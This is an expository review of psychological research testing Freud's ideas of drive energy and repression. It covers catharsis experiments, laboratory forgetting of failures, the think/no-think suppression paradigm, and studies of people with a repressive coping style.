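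The British zoologist Robert Hinde criticised the idea of drive energy in papers published between 1956 and 1960. He pointed out that nerve cells do not let impulses pile up behind a barrier. He also argued that a single level of energy could not explain animals' behaviour. If one level controlled a behaviour, an animal with a high level should respond sooner, more often, more intensely and to weaker stimuli. When researchers measured these separately, the measures often agreed poorly. Beer likewise found that one measure of a gull's readiness to incubate its eggs could contradict another.

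Hinde's chaffinches are the clearest example. Chaffinches mob predators, calling and flitting around them, but they respond less if an experimenter repeats the stimulus that provokes the mobbing. In the tank model, the response weakens because the tank is emptying, and it should recover as the tank refills. Hinde needed several processes to explain his results. Some effects wore off in seconds, some in minutes and some only after weeks. Some strengthened the response and others weakened it. Some applied only to the stimulus the bird had already met, so a bird that stopped reacting to one stimulus could still react to another, which means it had not run out of mobbing energy.

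Ethologists had already tried to make the theory less open to objection by changing its language. A 1949 conference in Cambridge recommended a term that meant only how likely an animal was to do something in a given situation, and researchers later shortened the term to "tendency". Beer found that some researchers then used tendencies to explain behavior. Saying that a bird flees because it has a strong tendency to flee explains nothing if its past fleeing is the only evidence for the tendency.

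Lorenz's model fits dustbathing better, in which hens work loose dirt through their feathers. Vestergaard, Damm and colleagues (1999), in *Regulation of dustbathing in feathered and featherless domestic chicks*, studied chicks without feathers and chicks trained to dustbathe on glass with sand underneath. Neither group could clean its plumage by dustbathing, yet both did it more the longer they had gone without, and compensated when the experimenters had cut an earlier bout short. Van Liere and Wiepkema, in *Effects of long-term deprivation of sand on dustbathing behaviour in laying hens*, kept hens without sand for 21 weeks. The hens made dustbathing movements on a bare floor, much as Lorenz would have expected.

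These results show that a need to perform a behaviour can grow with time, which is an important part of what Lorenz claimed, but they do not require a store of energy. Vestergaard and colleagues suggested that a chick might have one mechanism that registers the time since its last dustbath and another that counts its movements during the bath. Widowski and Duncan (2000), in *Working for a dustbath*, found that deprived hens were not clearly willing to work harder to reach a dusty surface than hens that had recently bathed, although they were more likely to dustbathe once they got there. The researchers thought these results were better explained by hens taking a good opportunity when they see one than by a need that causes suffering while it goes unmet.

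### Repression without psychic energy

Bowlby wanted to keep psychoanalysis but replace its theory of motivation. In his account, information from the senses starts a behaviour, and further information about its results guides it and eventually stops it. The only energy involved is ordinary physical energy. A small child who has lost sight of his mother cries and looks for her, and finding her ends the search. Bowlby argued that his account explained why behaviour stops, which the energy model explained badly, and that researchers could test it by changing what the child perceives.

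Bowlby thought that repression did not depend on psychic energy. His colleague James Robertson had watched children of about fifteen to thirty months during stays in hospitals and residential nurseries. They first cried and searched for their mothers, then became withdrawn, and then seemed cheerful again. But when the mother visited, a child at this last stage might turn away from her as if he had lost all interest. Bowlby took this to mean that the child had repressed his feelings for her. After going home, some children clung to their mothers for weeks or months, while others continued to reject them.

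An observer can see the indifference but not the repression, and a child who turns away may simply be angry. If Bowlby was right, though, the feelings survived and could affect the child later without any pressure building up. Their return would depend on events, such as going home to the mother. Freud had also said that a recent experience could awaken repressed material, which is consistent with Bowlby's theory. But the theory gives no reason to think that a feeling pushes harder the longer a person keeps it out of awareness.

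### Does hitting something use up anger?

Many people believe that anger builds up and that they should let it out before they explode. The idea goes back partly to Freud and his colleague Josef Breuer, who in the 1890s treated hysteria by helping patients express the emotion connected with a past event. They called this catharsis, from the Greek for cleansing, and wrote that an injured person's reaction has its full effect if it is adequate, "like revenge".

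Psychologists began testing this in the 1950s. In one experiment, Hornberger (1959) had an assistant insult the participants, and half of them then hammered nails for ten minutes. Those who hammered were more hostile to the assistant afterwards than those who did not.

Bushman, in *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (2002), ran a much larger experiment with 600 American students, half of them women. Each student wrote a short essay on abortion and got it back with very low marks and a comment calling it one of the worst the reader had ever seen. The marks supposedly came from another student, who did not exist. Bushman then randomly assigned the students to three groups of 200. One group hit a punching bag while thinking about the critic, with a photograph to help them. Another hit the bag while thinking about getting fit. The control group sat quietly for two minutes.

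Bushman measured anger by asking the students how well fifteen words, such as "furious", described them. Total scores could range from 15 to 75. The average was 29.8 for students who had thought about the critic, 27.3 for those who had thought about fitness and 26.3 for those who had sat still. He measured aggression by letting the students punish the critic with blasts of noise in a reaction-time game. Those who had thought about the critic again scored highest, and those who had sat still scored lowest.

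The differences were small, and only some were statistically reliable. Students who hit the bag while thinking about the critic were angrier and more aggressive than the control group, who sat still. Those who thought about fitness while hitting it did not differ reliably from the control group on either measure. Bushman concluded that doing nothing works better than venting, but he had no group that thought about the critic without hitting anything, so brooding alone could have caused the increase. The experiment does show that hitting the bag failed to make students less angry or aggressive than those who sat still, which it should have done if hitting drains anger away.

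In earlier research, Bushman had tested whether venting works only for people who believe in it. Participants read a message either for or against catharsis and then hit a punching bag. Those who had read that venting would help were more aggressive afterwards than those who had read that it would not.

Kjærvik and Bushman (2024), in *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal*, combined 154 studies with 10,189 participants. Activities that calm the body, such as relaxation and meditation, reduced anger and aggression by an average of 0.63 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Activities that excite the body, such as running or hitting a bag, reduced them by an average of only 0.02, with a margin of error that ran from a small decrease to a small increase.

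The effect varied by activity. Jogging increased anger, while ball sports and aerobic exercise reduced it, though the estimate for ball sports came from only seven results. Punching or kicking an object lowered anger by 0.13 standard deviations, but this estimate also came from seven results and could easily be due to chance. These figures do not support the popular warning that hitting things makes people angrier. They also count against the idea that aggression drains anger, because aggressive activities reduced anger no more than other exertion did, and people calmed down most through activities that gave their anger no outlet.

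The case for calming activities also has weaknesses. Most of the evidence came from participants' self-reports, and the few studies that used other people's reports found a small and uncertain benefit. The effect was also much smaller, at 0.22, when researchers had provoked the participants beforehand. Many of the participants who were not provoked may have had little anger to drain.

Psychological Self-Help, an online self-help book, objects that hitting a punching bag is not what therapists mean by catharsis. This is a fair objection to using the experiments against Freud's treatment. Breuer and Freud wanted patients to recover a forgotten event and the emotion that belonged to it, whereas the students in Bushman's experiments knew who had insulted them. The experiments tested the more general idea that expressing an impulse uses it up, rather than repression itself, and the evidence against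 that idea is fairly consistent.

### What modern defenders keep

Some of Freud's defenders say he never relied on discharge alone. James Strachey, his English translator, told Bowlby that in the *Project* a perception from outside starts an action and a new perception stops it, which is close to feedback. Freud also wrote in 1915 that only removing the stimulation at its source can satisfy a drive. Bowlby agreed that feedback fits this passage better than discharge does, but he thought Freud had never developed the idea. He also saw an important difference between Freud's principle of inertia and homeostasis, which keeps body temperature, for example, within safe limits. A system that follows the principle of inertia tends to reduce excitation to zero, and a body that reduced everything to zero would die.

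More recent defenders work in neuropsychoanalysis, a field that tries to join psychoanalysis to brain research. Some connect Freud's energy with a current theory in which the brain works to minimise "free energy". This is a statistical quantity that reflects how poorly the brain's expectations match sensory input, and it does not build up like water. The neuropsychologist and psychoanalyst Mark Solms treats a drive as the demand that a bodily need makes on the mind. A person feels this demand, for instance as hunger, when the body has moved too far from the state it requires.

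A feedback model of drives replaces the tank of the energy model but keeps Freud's view that lasting bodily needs motivate people whether or not they are aware of them. It can also explain why pressure grows when a bodily shortage grows, as in someone who has not eaten. Aggression is harder to fit in, because no obvious bodily shortage gets worse the longer a person goes without acting aggressively.

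## Laboratory experiments on forgetting threatening material

Bowlby kept the idea of repression but gave up psychic energy. The failure of energy models leaves open whether people forget things because remembering them hurts. Psychologists have tried to produce such forgetting in the laboratory since the 1930s. For decades they made students fail at a task and then tested what they remembered. More recently, they have asked people to keep a memory out of mind on purpose.

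### Forgetting one's failures

In 1927 the psychologist Bluma Zeigarnik gave people a series of small tasks and interrupted some of them. They later remembered more of the interrupted tasks than of the finished ones. The American psychologist Saul Rosenzweig saw that the same method could test Freud's theory. If he presented the tasks as a test of ability, an interrupted task would feel like a failure, and people should repress it.

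Rosenzweig found that people who thought their ability was at stake recalled fewer interrupted tasks relative to finished ones. But Butterfield explains in *The Interruption of Tasks* (1964) that a lower ratio doesn't necessarily mean people forgot their failures. Someone who recalls six failures and nine successes has a lower ratio than someone who recalls six of each, but has forgotten no more failures. Rosenzweig himself suggested that people under pressure had remembered more successes, not fewer failures, and another psychologist confirmed this by reanalysing his data.

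Later experiments had conflicting results. Telling people that the tasks measured ability lowered their recall of interrupted tasks in six of the experiments Butterfield reviewed, made no difference in five and raised it in one. Personality explained part of the conflict. Under pressure, people with a strong need to achieve tended to remember more of their failures, while those with a weak need tended to remember fewer.

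Butterfield's main objection, which applies even to the favourable results, is that people can only repress what they have first taken in. They usually spend less time on an interrupted task, and anxiety may keep them from absorbing it, so they may recall it badly because they never learned it well.

Caron and Wallach, in *Recall of Interrupted Tasks Under Stress* (1957), devised a way to distinguish between the two explanations. They gave 117 Harvard freshmen sixteen scrambled sentences to put in order, half of which had no solution. Some students did this in a relaxed setting. The others believed they were taking a demanding intelligence test, alongside two confident students who seemed to solve everything but were working for the experimenters. Many became visibly upset, and one later reported thinking that he did not belong at Harvard. Before asking them to recall the sentences, the experimenters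 told some of the students in the stressful setting that the test was a hoax. If these students had repressed their failures, they should have been able to remember them after learning this.

Learning of the hoax did not improve recall. Students from private schools, the group that seemed to forget failures, recalled an average of 3.3 unsolved sentences in the relaxed setting and 2.2 under stress. Those who had learned of the hoax recalled 1.9. Caron and Wallach concluded that these students had never properly learned the sentences they failed to solve.

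Another result fitted repression better. The experimenters flashed words on a screen and made them brighter until the students could read them. Under stress, private-school students needed more light for words connected with the test, such as "examination", than for neutral words, and this difference mostly disappeared in those who knew about the hoax. Caron and Wallach thought that these students had repressed the whole experience of failing. But the students surely knew that they had just taken a test, and being slow to read a word is different from forgetting an event. Caron and Wallach also divided the students by type of school only after finding that, of many measures, it best predicted recall under stress.

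### Failure, reassurance and distraction

In experiments published in the early 1950s, A. F. Zeller dealt with the problem of learning by testing people before he threatened them. Students learned a list of nonsense syllables, and Zeller checked how well they knew it. They then tried to tap a set of blocks in the right order, and he arranged for some of them to fail badly. These students remembered fewer syllables than those who did well. After Zeller let them succeed and reassured them, their recall caught up.

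This looks much more like repression. The memories came back without further study once the threat ended, so they must have survived. Ordinary forgetting does not reverse when a person's mood improves.

Distraction is a simpler explanation, however. A student who has just failed may worry about it and have less attention for remembering syllables. Reassurance ends the worry, and recall improves. The syllables were also harmless in themselves, so it is unclear why anyone would need to repress them.

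David Holmes, a psychologist at the University of Kansas, compared repression and distraction as explanations in an experiment published in 1972. Students learned some words and then received made-up personality test results that were alarming, flattering or neutral. Both the alarming and the flattering results made recall worse, and the differences disappeared once Holmes revealed the deception. People have no reason to repress words they associate with praise, but praise can distract them as much as criticism. In an earlier experiment, Thomas D'Zurilla had asked students what they were thinking about before the recall test. Those he had threatened reported dwelling on the threat more than the others did, whereas repression should have made them think about it less.

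Emotion can also produce effects in perception that look like repression. In *The unified theory of repression* (2006), Erdelyi describes an experiment in which he and a colleague briefly showed observant Jewish students a picture surrounded by neutral symbols. The students took in fewer of the symbols around a swastika than around a window, which looked like a defense against the sight. But a Star of David had the same effect. Both emblems drew attention away from the symbols around them.

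Holmes reviewed the research in 1974 and again in 1990, by which time it covered sixty years. He concluded that no controlled laboratory study had demonstrated repression, and that distraction and other familiar processes explained the results better. His conclusion about these experiments was reasonable, since none of the results required repression to explain them. But it is weaker evidence that repression never happens, because failing at a puzzle is minor compared with the wishes Freud had in mind, and no researcher could ethically give students anything comparable.

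During the 1990s, people who doubted recovered memories of childhood sexual abuse often cited Holmes's second review. Gleaves (1996), in *Evidence for "Repression"*, objected that the review could not support their position, because Holmes had not examined memory loss after trauma or asked whether people can recover accurate memories of it. Gleaves was right, because whether people forget abuse has to be studied in people who suffered it. But his objection does not make the laboratory results more favourable to Freud.

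### Does deliberate avoidance count?

Erdelyi argues that Holmes and most other psychologists were testing a definition that was not Freud's. He traces the textbook distinction between repression and suppression to a 1936 book by Freud's daughter Anna, and says that Freud used the two words interchangeably. In 1893 Freud and Breuer wrote of things a patient had "intentionally repressed". A later editor says in a footnote that "intentionally" refers only to a motive, but Erdelyi finds this hard to believe, because many patients in Freud and Breuer's early cases knowingly pushed thoughts away.

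He therefore defines repression as any process that makes something less accessible to consciousness, whether or not it serves as a defence against distress. If repression includes deliberate avoidance, he writes, "then everybody believes in repression."

Erdelyi's example is a young man, B., whose brother had died five years earlier. B. could not bear to go to the funeral, avoided reminders of his brother and let acquaintances believe that he was still alive. At the third session of therapy, B. said he remembered his brother only "like smoke". At the fourth, after he had begun to talk about his brother, he said he remembered more. His brother's face had also appeared to him while he was trying to have sex with his girlfriend, which Erdelyi counts as a return of the repressed. Yet B. knew what he was avoiding, and the face came back undisguised. Erdelyi acknowledges that nobody independently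 measured how much B. remembered at any stage.

Erdelyi also points out that none of the experiments Holmes reviewed tried to establish whether the forgetting was unconscious, so by Holmes's own definition they did not test repression. This is a fair criticism of Holmes, but it also means those experiments could not have supported Freud's unconscious process either.

The journal published replies with the article. John Kihlstrom, a psychologist who studies unconscious processes, called repression a will-o'-the-wisp. The memory researchers Harlene Hayne, Maryanne Garry and Elizabeth Loftus argued that scientific evidence for repression was still lacking. Simon Boag questioned whether repression could be a conscious process.

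The disagreement is partly about what "repression" means. Few psychologists doubt that people avoid painful thoughts or that a memory fades when they do. They doubt that people can lose a memory without knowing that they have lost it or why. Erdelyi answers that consciousness shades gradually into unconsciousness, as day does into night. That may be true, but B.'s case still differs from that of the young woman who had forgotten her thought at her sister's deathbed, because he could tell his therapist what he was avoiding and she could not have told Freud.

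### Think/no-think

Erdelyi found support in a newer kind of experiment. Anderson and Green (2001), in *Suppressing unwanted memories by executive control*, adapted a test in which people have to stop themselves from making a movement. In their three-stage version, now called think/no-think, people try to stop themselves from remembering.

1. Students learn 40 pairs of words, such as "ordeal" and "roach", until they can supply at least half of the second words when they see the first.
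2. The first words then appear on a screen one at a time. For some of them, the students say the partner aloud. For others, they have to look at the word for four seconds without letting its partner come to mind, and they hear a loud beep if they say it. A word may appear once, eight times or sixteen times. Some words do not appear at all, which provides a baseline.
3. Finally, the students try to recall every partner, including those they have been suppressing. One test uses the original cue, "ordeal". Another uses a new cue, "insect" and the letter r.

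In the first experiment, 32 students recalled these percentages of the words:

| Times the cue appeared | Suppressed words, original cue | Suppressed words, new cue | Practised words, original cue | Practised words, new cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 88 | 84 | 84 |
| 1 | 81 | 88 | 89 | 89 |
| 8 | 75 | 83 | 98 | 92 |
| 16 | 72 | 81 | 99 | 91 |

A reminder normally strengthens a memory, but here sixteen reminders left students remembering less than if they had seen none. Students also found it harder to recall "roach" from the new cue, "insect". If they had only learned to think of something else when they saw "ordeal", or if only the link between "ordeal" and "roach" had weakened, "insect" should have brought "roach" to mind as easily as before. Anderson and Green therefore inferred that suppression had made the memory itself less accessible, a process they called inhibition. Some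 researchers still think interference from other thoughts can account for both results.

Anderson and Green ran further experiments to rule out other explanations. Students might have remembered the words but kept quiet, so the researchers paid for correct answers, and the forgetting remained. Students might also have been trying to please the experimenters, so in another version the researchers said they expected suppressed words to be remembered better. Most students believed them but still forgot the words. In the last experiment, students thought of the partner word without saying it, and this caused no forgetting, so holding back speech was not enough to explain the effect.

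### How reliable is the effect?

Other researchers have often, but not always, found the effect. In 2006 one group found no reliable forgetting in three attempts, including a close copy of the original experiment. In *Suppression-induced forgetting*, Wiechert, Loewy and colleagues (2023) tested 150 adults over video calls after publishing their plan. Suppression lowered recall by only 0.03 standard deviations with the original cue and 0.06 with a new one. They calculated that the results with the original cue were about eight times as likely if suppression had no effect as if it had one, and the results with the new cue about six times as likely.

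*Forgetting as a Consequence of Retrieval Suppression* (Clark and colleagues, 2025) combined 500 results from 120 studies. On average, suppression reduced recall by about six percentage points with the original cue and five or six with a new one, or roughly one extra word forgotten in every seventeen. Clark and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, with large differences between studies. If the true effect is about 0.3, an experiment with 32 people will fail to detect it more often than not, which could explain many of the failures to find it. Small samples do not explain Wiechert and colleagues' result, because 150 people should have been enough to detect the effect. Their online format may have mattered, as they acknowledge.

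The most recent evidence has not settled the question. Wolsink, Jacob and Merz (2026), in *Memory Suppression Does Not Slow Down, but Retrieval Practice Speeds Up Later Recall*, tested 80 people and found that they recalled 87% of suppressed words and 89% of baseline words. This difference was barely statistically significant in a conventional test, but a second analysis found the data about equally likely with or without an effect. The researchers also looked for subtler traces of suppression in response times, but people did not take reliably longer to recall suppressed words.

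Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, judges the evidence more favourably and notes that most statistical checks in Clark and colleagues' analysis found no sign of missing negative studies. A replication across several laboratories was under way when she wrote. Anderson's group attributes some failures to the way researchers run the task. *Everything you ever wanted to know about the Think/No-Think task* (Nardo and Anderson, 2024) provides tutorial videos, questionnaires and computer code to help others run it properly. Participants who secretly rehearse the words they are told to suppress will spoil the experiment, but if the effect appears only under such careful conditions, it may not explain much forgetting in ordinary life. The current best estimate is a small average effect that varies widely between settings.

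Brain scans offer some independent support. While people suppress a memory, areas at the front of the brain that help control behaviour become more active, and the hippocampus, which is important for remembering, becomes less active. According to *Tracing memory suppression and transformation*, this pattern is consistent with inhibition but does not prove that all such forgetting has a single cause.

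### Does a suppressed thought bounce back?

Anderson and Green drew on well-known research when they told students to expect better memory for suppressed words. In the 1980s the psychologist Daniel Wegner asked people not to think about a white bear for several minutes and then let them think about anything. They thought about white bears more often than people who had never tried to avoid them. This rebound is the nearest laboratory counterpart to the idea that a banished thought returns with greater force, although here the thought returns unchanged rather than as a symptom.

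Niczyporuk reports that three meta-analyses found a small to medium rebound on average. But in one of them, 46% of the results went in the opposite direction, and the effect was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for studies that had probably gone unpublished. While people are trying to suppress a thought, they usually have it less often, unless they are also doing another demanding task.

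The two methods differ in ways that might explain their conflicting results. White-bear instructions name the thought people must avoid, so people have to keep it in mind to know what is forbidden, whereas think/no-think trials show only the cue. The white-bear method also relies on people reporting their own thoughts, and they may disagree about whether a passing memory of the instructions counts as the forbidden thought.

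### From word pairs to repression

Anderson and Green argued that their results offer "a viable model for repression". The results do give Freud's theory a possible mechanism. If people can make a memory harder to recall by refusing to think of it, then motivated forgetting requires only the self-control people use to stop a movement. Wessel (2024), in *Suppression-Induced Forgetting as a Model for Repression*, points out that the case for inhibition rests particularly on tests with new cues, but Niczyporuk finds the effect less robust in those tests.

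The experiments do not show that the process can be unconscious, because an experimenter tells every participant which words to avoid. Anderson and Green suggested that deliberately pushing a memory away could become a habit that people later carry out without meaning to. This is plausible, but their students suppressed each word for only about a minute in total and took the memory test soon afterwards. Hestermann, Kehyayan and colleagues, in *Testing the Relationship Between Empirical Paradigms of Repression and Suppression*, therefore treat think/no-think as a measure of suppression only. For repression they use a test based on free association, which they consider a better match for an unconscious process that begins in conflict and persists through resistance.

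The motive is also different. Students suppress "roach" because they have agreed to follow instructions, not out of shame. More personal material does seem to produce more forgetting, since Clark and colleagues found larger effects for people's own memories and worries than for words or pictures. But Wolsink and colleagues found that people did not forget unpleasant words such as "death" more readily than neutral ones.

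Freud's claim that repressed material persists fits these results better than his claim about pressure. Students could still recall 72% of the suppressed words after sixteen attempts at suppression, but there is no sign of growing pressure. Niczyporuk describes experiments in which unwanted memories intruded less often as people kept suppressing them. Freud also thought that a repressed idea gets around the barrier through something connected with it. A new cue offers such a connection, but "roach" was harder to recall that way too. Some experiments have found the same weakening with indirect tests, which look for traces of a memory without asking people to recall it.

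Clinical results are harder to interpret. An earlier meta-analysis found no significant forgetting overall among people with psychiatric disorders or related traits such as high anxiety, while people with a repressive coping style, who report little distress, forgot more than average. If suppressed memories caused symptoms, one might expect people who suppress well to have more symptoms. Freud could reply that illness begins when repression fails, so patients should be bad at repressing. Testing that reply would require measuring people's ability to suppress before they became ill, because anxiety or depression could itself weaken that ability.

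## People who report calm while their bodies show stress

People with a repressive coping style say they are rarely anxious, and they forgot more than average in think/no-think experiments. Psychologists usually identify them by a method that Weinberger, Schwartz and Davidson introduced in *Low-anxious, high-anxious, and repressive coping styles* (1979). The method addresses an old problem in stress research, which is that people's reports of their own anxiety often disagree with how they behave and how their bodies react. Someone who reports little anxiety may be calm, or may be as tense as anyone else without saying so or even knowing it.

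### Four groups from two questionnaires

Weinberger and colleagues combined two questionnaires. The Taylor Manifest Anxiety Scale asks about worry, tension and similar complaints. The Marlowe–Crowne Social Desirability Scale lists admirable habits that hardly anyone has all the time, such as being polite even to disagreeable people. Those who claim many of them get a high score, which psychologists call defensiveness. High and low scores on the two scales give four groups:

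| | Low defensiveness | High defensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| **Low reported anxiety** | Truly low-anxious | Repressors |
| **High reported anxiety** | High-anxious | Defensive high-anxious |

*Deceiving others or deceiving themselves?* (Myers, 2000), a magazine article for psychologists, describes the typical repressor as a colleague who arrives early for meetings, never seems to forget anything and does not lose his temper. Myers puts repressors at 10 to 20% of the population, but the figure depends on the cutoff scores researchers use. In *Repressive coping style and positive self-presentation*, Furnham, Petrides and colleagues (2003) split 259 people at the average score on each scale and classified 76 of them (29%) as repressors.

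Douglas Crowne and David Marlowe published their scale in 1960 to detect people who give flattering answers about themselves. Within four years they decided that it mainly measured a real difference in personality. In *Repressive and Defensive Coping During Fear and Anger*, Pauls and Stemmler cite later research in which high scorers generally believed their answers and tried to live up to them, though high scorers may still exaggerate when they want someone's approval.

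### Forty students and a phrase association task

Weinberger and colleagues gave 40 male college students a phrase association task, in which they responded to each phrase with whatever came to mind. The researchers recorded heart rate, forehead muscle tension and brief changes in the skin's electrical resistance, which reflect sweating. They also measured how long the students took to answer, how much they avoided the content of the phrases and how often their speech became disturbed.

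On all six measures, repressors were more stressed than truly low-anxious students, although they had reported even less anxiety. High-anxious students showed a different pattern that suggested an intermediate level of anxiety.

Freud also relied on slow and evasive answers, but he had no comparison group. Weinberger and colleagues compared repressors with truly low-anxious students, which is the right comparison because both groups said they were calm. However, the experiment was small and left out the defensive high-anxious group, so it could not show whether the extra stress was specific to repressors or common to defensive people in general.

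In 1983, Jens Asendorpf and Klaus Scherer ran a similar task with all four groups. Repressors again reported little anxiety while their hearts reacted strongly, and their faces looked more anxious than those of the low-anxious group. According to Pauls and Stemmler, the defensive high-anxious group did not show the same bodily effects, which suggests that defensiveness alone did not cause them.

### Does an audience matter?

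Repressors may react most strongly when something threatens their picture of themselves as calm and competent. Newton and Contrada (1992), in *Repressive Coping and Verbal-Autonomic Response Dissociation*, asked women to give a speech about their least desirable personality trait. Some spoke in front of one researcher, while others believed three were watching. Repressors' heart rates rose more than their reports of distress would suggest, but only with the larger audience. In both conditions, high-anxious women reported more distress than their heart rates indicated.

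Barger, Kircher and Croyle (1997), in *The effects of social context and defensiveness on the physiological responses*, gave a similar speech task to 119 students and did not find this effect of the audience. A public setting changed students' reactions in general but did not affect repressors differently. Repressors did stand out in how often their skin conductance jumped, another sign of sweating, but not in heart rate. Both experiments found something unusual about repressors, but on different measures and under different conditions. Recording several bodily responses gives researchers several chances to find a gap, so agreement on a single measure would be more convincing. Skin responses come closest to such agreement. In nearly all the studies Pauls and Stemmler reviewed that recorded spontaneous changes in skin conductance, repressors or defensive people reacted more strongly to threat.

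Pauls and Stemmler also ran their own experiment. They told 38 women they would soon have to give a speech about the European Union in front of a supposed speech expert. Repressors reported fewer negative feelings than the others, but their frowning muscle was more active. Another 40 women worked on difficult tasks while the experimenter criticised them unfairly. The more defensive a woman was, the more her diastolic blood pressure (the lower of the two usual readings) rose and the more active her smiling muscle was. Pauls and Stemmler had predicted the smiles, on the theory that defensive people try to appease a critic.

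A more recent experiment found no extra bodily stress in repressors. Exner, Kampa and colleagues (2023), in *Repressive and vigilant coping styles in stress and relaxation*, had 96 students do timed arithmetic alone while explosions sounded and disturbing pictures appeared. On a scale from 0 to 9, repressors rated their stress about one point lower than "sensitizers", people who handle a threat by watching it closely. Their ratings were already lower before the test began. But their heart rate and blood pressure rose no more than the sensitizers' did. Exner and colleagues suspect that the gap between reported and bodily stress may appear only when the threat is social. The study identified repressors with a different questionnaire, although the two methods tend to pick out similar people.

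If repressors' and anxious people's hearts beat equally fast but repressors report less stress, the repressors may be underreporting or the anxious people may be overreporting. Newton and Contrada's high-anxious women show that overreporting does happen. Self-reported stress and bodily measures can also differ in people with no special coping style. *The association between self-reported stress and cardiovascular measures in daily life* (Vaessen, Rintala and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 studies that followed people through their ordinary routines. Only 35% of the review's 135 analyses found a significant association in the expected direction, according to *Real-Time Stress Experiences and Physiological and Psychological Responses Among LGBTQ+ Young Adults*. A calm report and a racing heart in one person are therefore weak evidence of repression. The case for repression depends on repressors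 showing a larger gap between reported and physical stress than truly low-anxious people do.

### Is there a separate repressive style?

Furnham and colleagues reviewed 59 studies and found fairly consistently that repressors usually describe themselves as healthy and well adjusted, while tests of attention, memory and bodily response suggest that they are highly sensitive to threatening information, especially about themselves. *The relationship between two types of impaired emotion processing* also describes the gap between self-report and bodily response as widely replicated. That fairly summarizes most studies, but it leaves out the failures to replicate that Pauls and Stemmler found.

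Furnham and colleagues then questioned whether researchers need a separate category for repressors. If anxious people rate their own intelligence lower whether or not they are defensive, repressors will rate themselves higher than anxious people simply because they report little anxiety. To justify the category, researchers need to show an interaction, meaning that the effect of anxiety depends on the level of defensiveness.

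Furnham and colleagues found no interaction between anxiety and defensiveness in their 259 participants, who had filled in questionnaires on emotional intelligence, estimates of their own IQ, impulsiveness and stoicism. This held even when they compared only people with extreme scores. They concluded that anxiety or defensiveness alone could explain many of the findings about repressors. But all their measures were self-reports, so the study provides little evidence about sweating or heart rate. Barger and colleagues found that high defensiveness alone could not account for repressors' skin responses.

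### Fewer bad memories of childhood

In *Recall of early experience and the repressive coping style*, Myers and Brewin (1994) found that repressors also recalled fewer negative childhood memories than other people, and had been older when the first one happened. *Do childhood memories colour social judgements of today?* replicated both results, comparing 20 repressors with 60 other women.

People who report few unhappy childhood memories may have had happier childhoods, or they may be less able to recall unhappy ones. In a later experiment, *Repressive coping and the recall of emotional material*, Myers and Brewin (1995) removed this uncertainty by having everyone learn the same story, which contained good and bad information about mothers and fathers. Repressors remembered fewer of the negative phrases than other participants did, but just as many of the positive ones.

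This is better evidence that repressors handle unpleasant material differently, but it does not show that they hold intact memories that are kept out of awareness. They may have paid less attention to the negative phrases to begin with, and Butterfield raised the same objection to the experiments on failure. Thinking less often about bad events in childhood could also weaken those memories, without anything unconsciously excluding them.

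### Deceiving others or themselves

Repressors may know that they are anxious and hide it to make a good impression. To test this, psychologists use a "bogus pipeline", in which they attach people to a machine and persuade them that it can detect lies. This gives people a reason to answer honestly.

When people retook the two personality questionnaires under these conditions, anxiety scores did not change significantly in any of the four groups. Defensiveness scores fell in all four, most sharply among repressors and defensive high-anxious people. Repressors had apparently exaggerated their virtues but not lied about how anxious they usually were.

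Results differed for reports of anxiety at a particular moment. Derakhshan and Eysenck (2005), in *When the bogus pipeline interferes with self-deceptive strategies*, had people solve easy and difficult anagrams, some with emotional content. Under ordinary conditions, repressors reported little anxiety and few negative thoughts. When they believed a machine would detect lies, they reported a lot of both and solved negative anagrams more slowly.

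Derakhshan and Eysenck offer two explanations. Repressors may have been hiding their anxiety and then admitted it, or the machine may have made them attend to feelings they normally ignore. Their slower anagram solving fits the second explanation better, because admitting to existing anxiety should not slow a person down. The machine may also have made repressors more anxious.

An experiment on avoidance also points to poor awareness. In *Intentional avoidance and social understanding in repressors and nonrepressors*, researchers asked people to give a public talk and then let them get out of it. Repressors were the most likely to avoid the talk and the least likely to give an emotional reason for doing so. They did not have this difficulty when explaining the behaviour of a person in a film. The researchers concluded that repressors feel anxiety but are not aware of it. Embarrassment could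 also explain why they were less likely to give an emotional reason for their own behaviour, since it is easier to call a stranger frightened than to say it of oneself.

The evidence best supports a mixture of sincere belief, inattention and some concern for appearances. None of these is quite what Freud meant by repression, which a fake lie detector should not be able to undo in a single experiment.

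### From a racing heart to a buried impulse

When people report calm while their bodies show stress, the mismatch shows at most that they are reacting to something without reporting the reaction, and perhaps without noticing it. Freud claimed much more, including that a particular wish keeps pressing for expression. A fast heartbeat does not reveal what a person is reacting to, and someone about to give a speech has an obvious reason to be nervous. Sexual arousal, which researchers have measured in prejudiced men, is a more specific response but also needs interpretation.

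Vigilance-avoidance theory explains this gap without any stored impulse. *The relationship between two types of impaired emotion processing* describes the theory as dividing a repressor's response to threat into two stages. A rapid alarm first sets off the bodily reaction. The repressor then turns attention away from the threat, which keeps most of the anxiety from becoming conscious. Some support comes from a brain-imaging study in which repressors showed increased early, automatic activity in response to threatening faces. On this account, the bodily reaction can end when the threat ends.

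*Long term consequences of suppression of intrusive anxious thoughts and repressive coping* (Geraerts, Merckelbach and colleagues, 2006) is the closest test of whether suppressed thoughts return. The researchers asked 160 people, 40 from each group, about thoughts of the most anxious events in their lives. In the laboratory, repressors reported the fewest such thoughts, whether or not they had been told to suppress them. Over the next seven days, they reported more intrusive thoughts about the events than any other group. This is striking because we would expect people who habitually play down their distress to report fewer.

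However, *Repressors report fewer intrusions following a laboratory stressor* found the opposite when researchers created the stressful event. Painful events from a person's own life may have effects that a brief laboratory stressor does not. Even the first result only partly matches Freud's return of the repressed, because the thoughts came back undisguised and concerned an event the repressors had named at the start.

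### Heart disease and bereavement

Studies of repressors' health can test whether their calm harms them over a longer period. In *Clinical events in coronary patients who report low distress*, Denollet, Martens and colleagues (2008) followed people with coronary artery disease. After adjusting for the severity of the disease and other risks, they estimated that repressors had 2.2 times the odds of dying or having a heart attack, with a margin of error from 1.1 to 4.1. This result is more persuasive than a health questionnaire would be, because a patient's wish to seem well cannot change whether he dies. But the wide margin means the true difference could be small.

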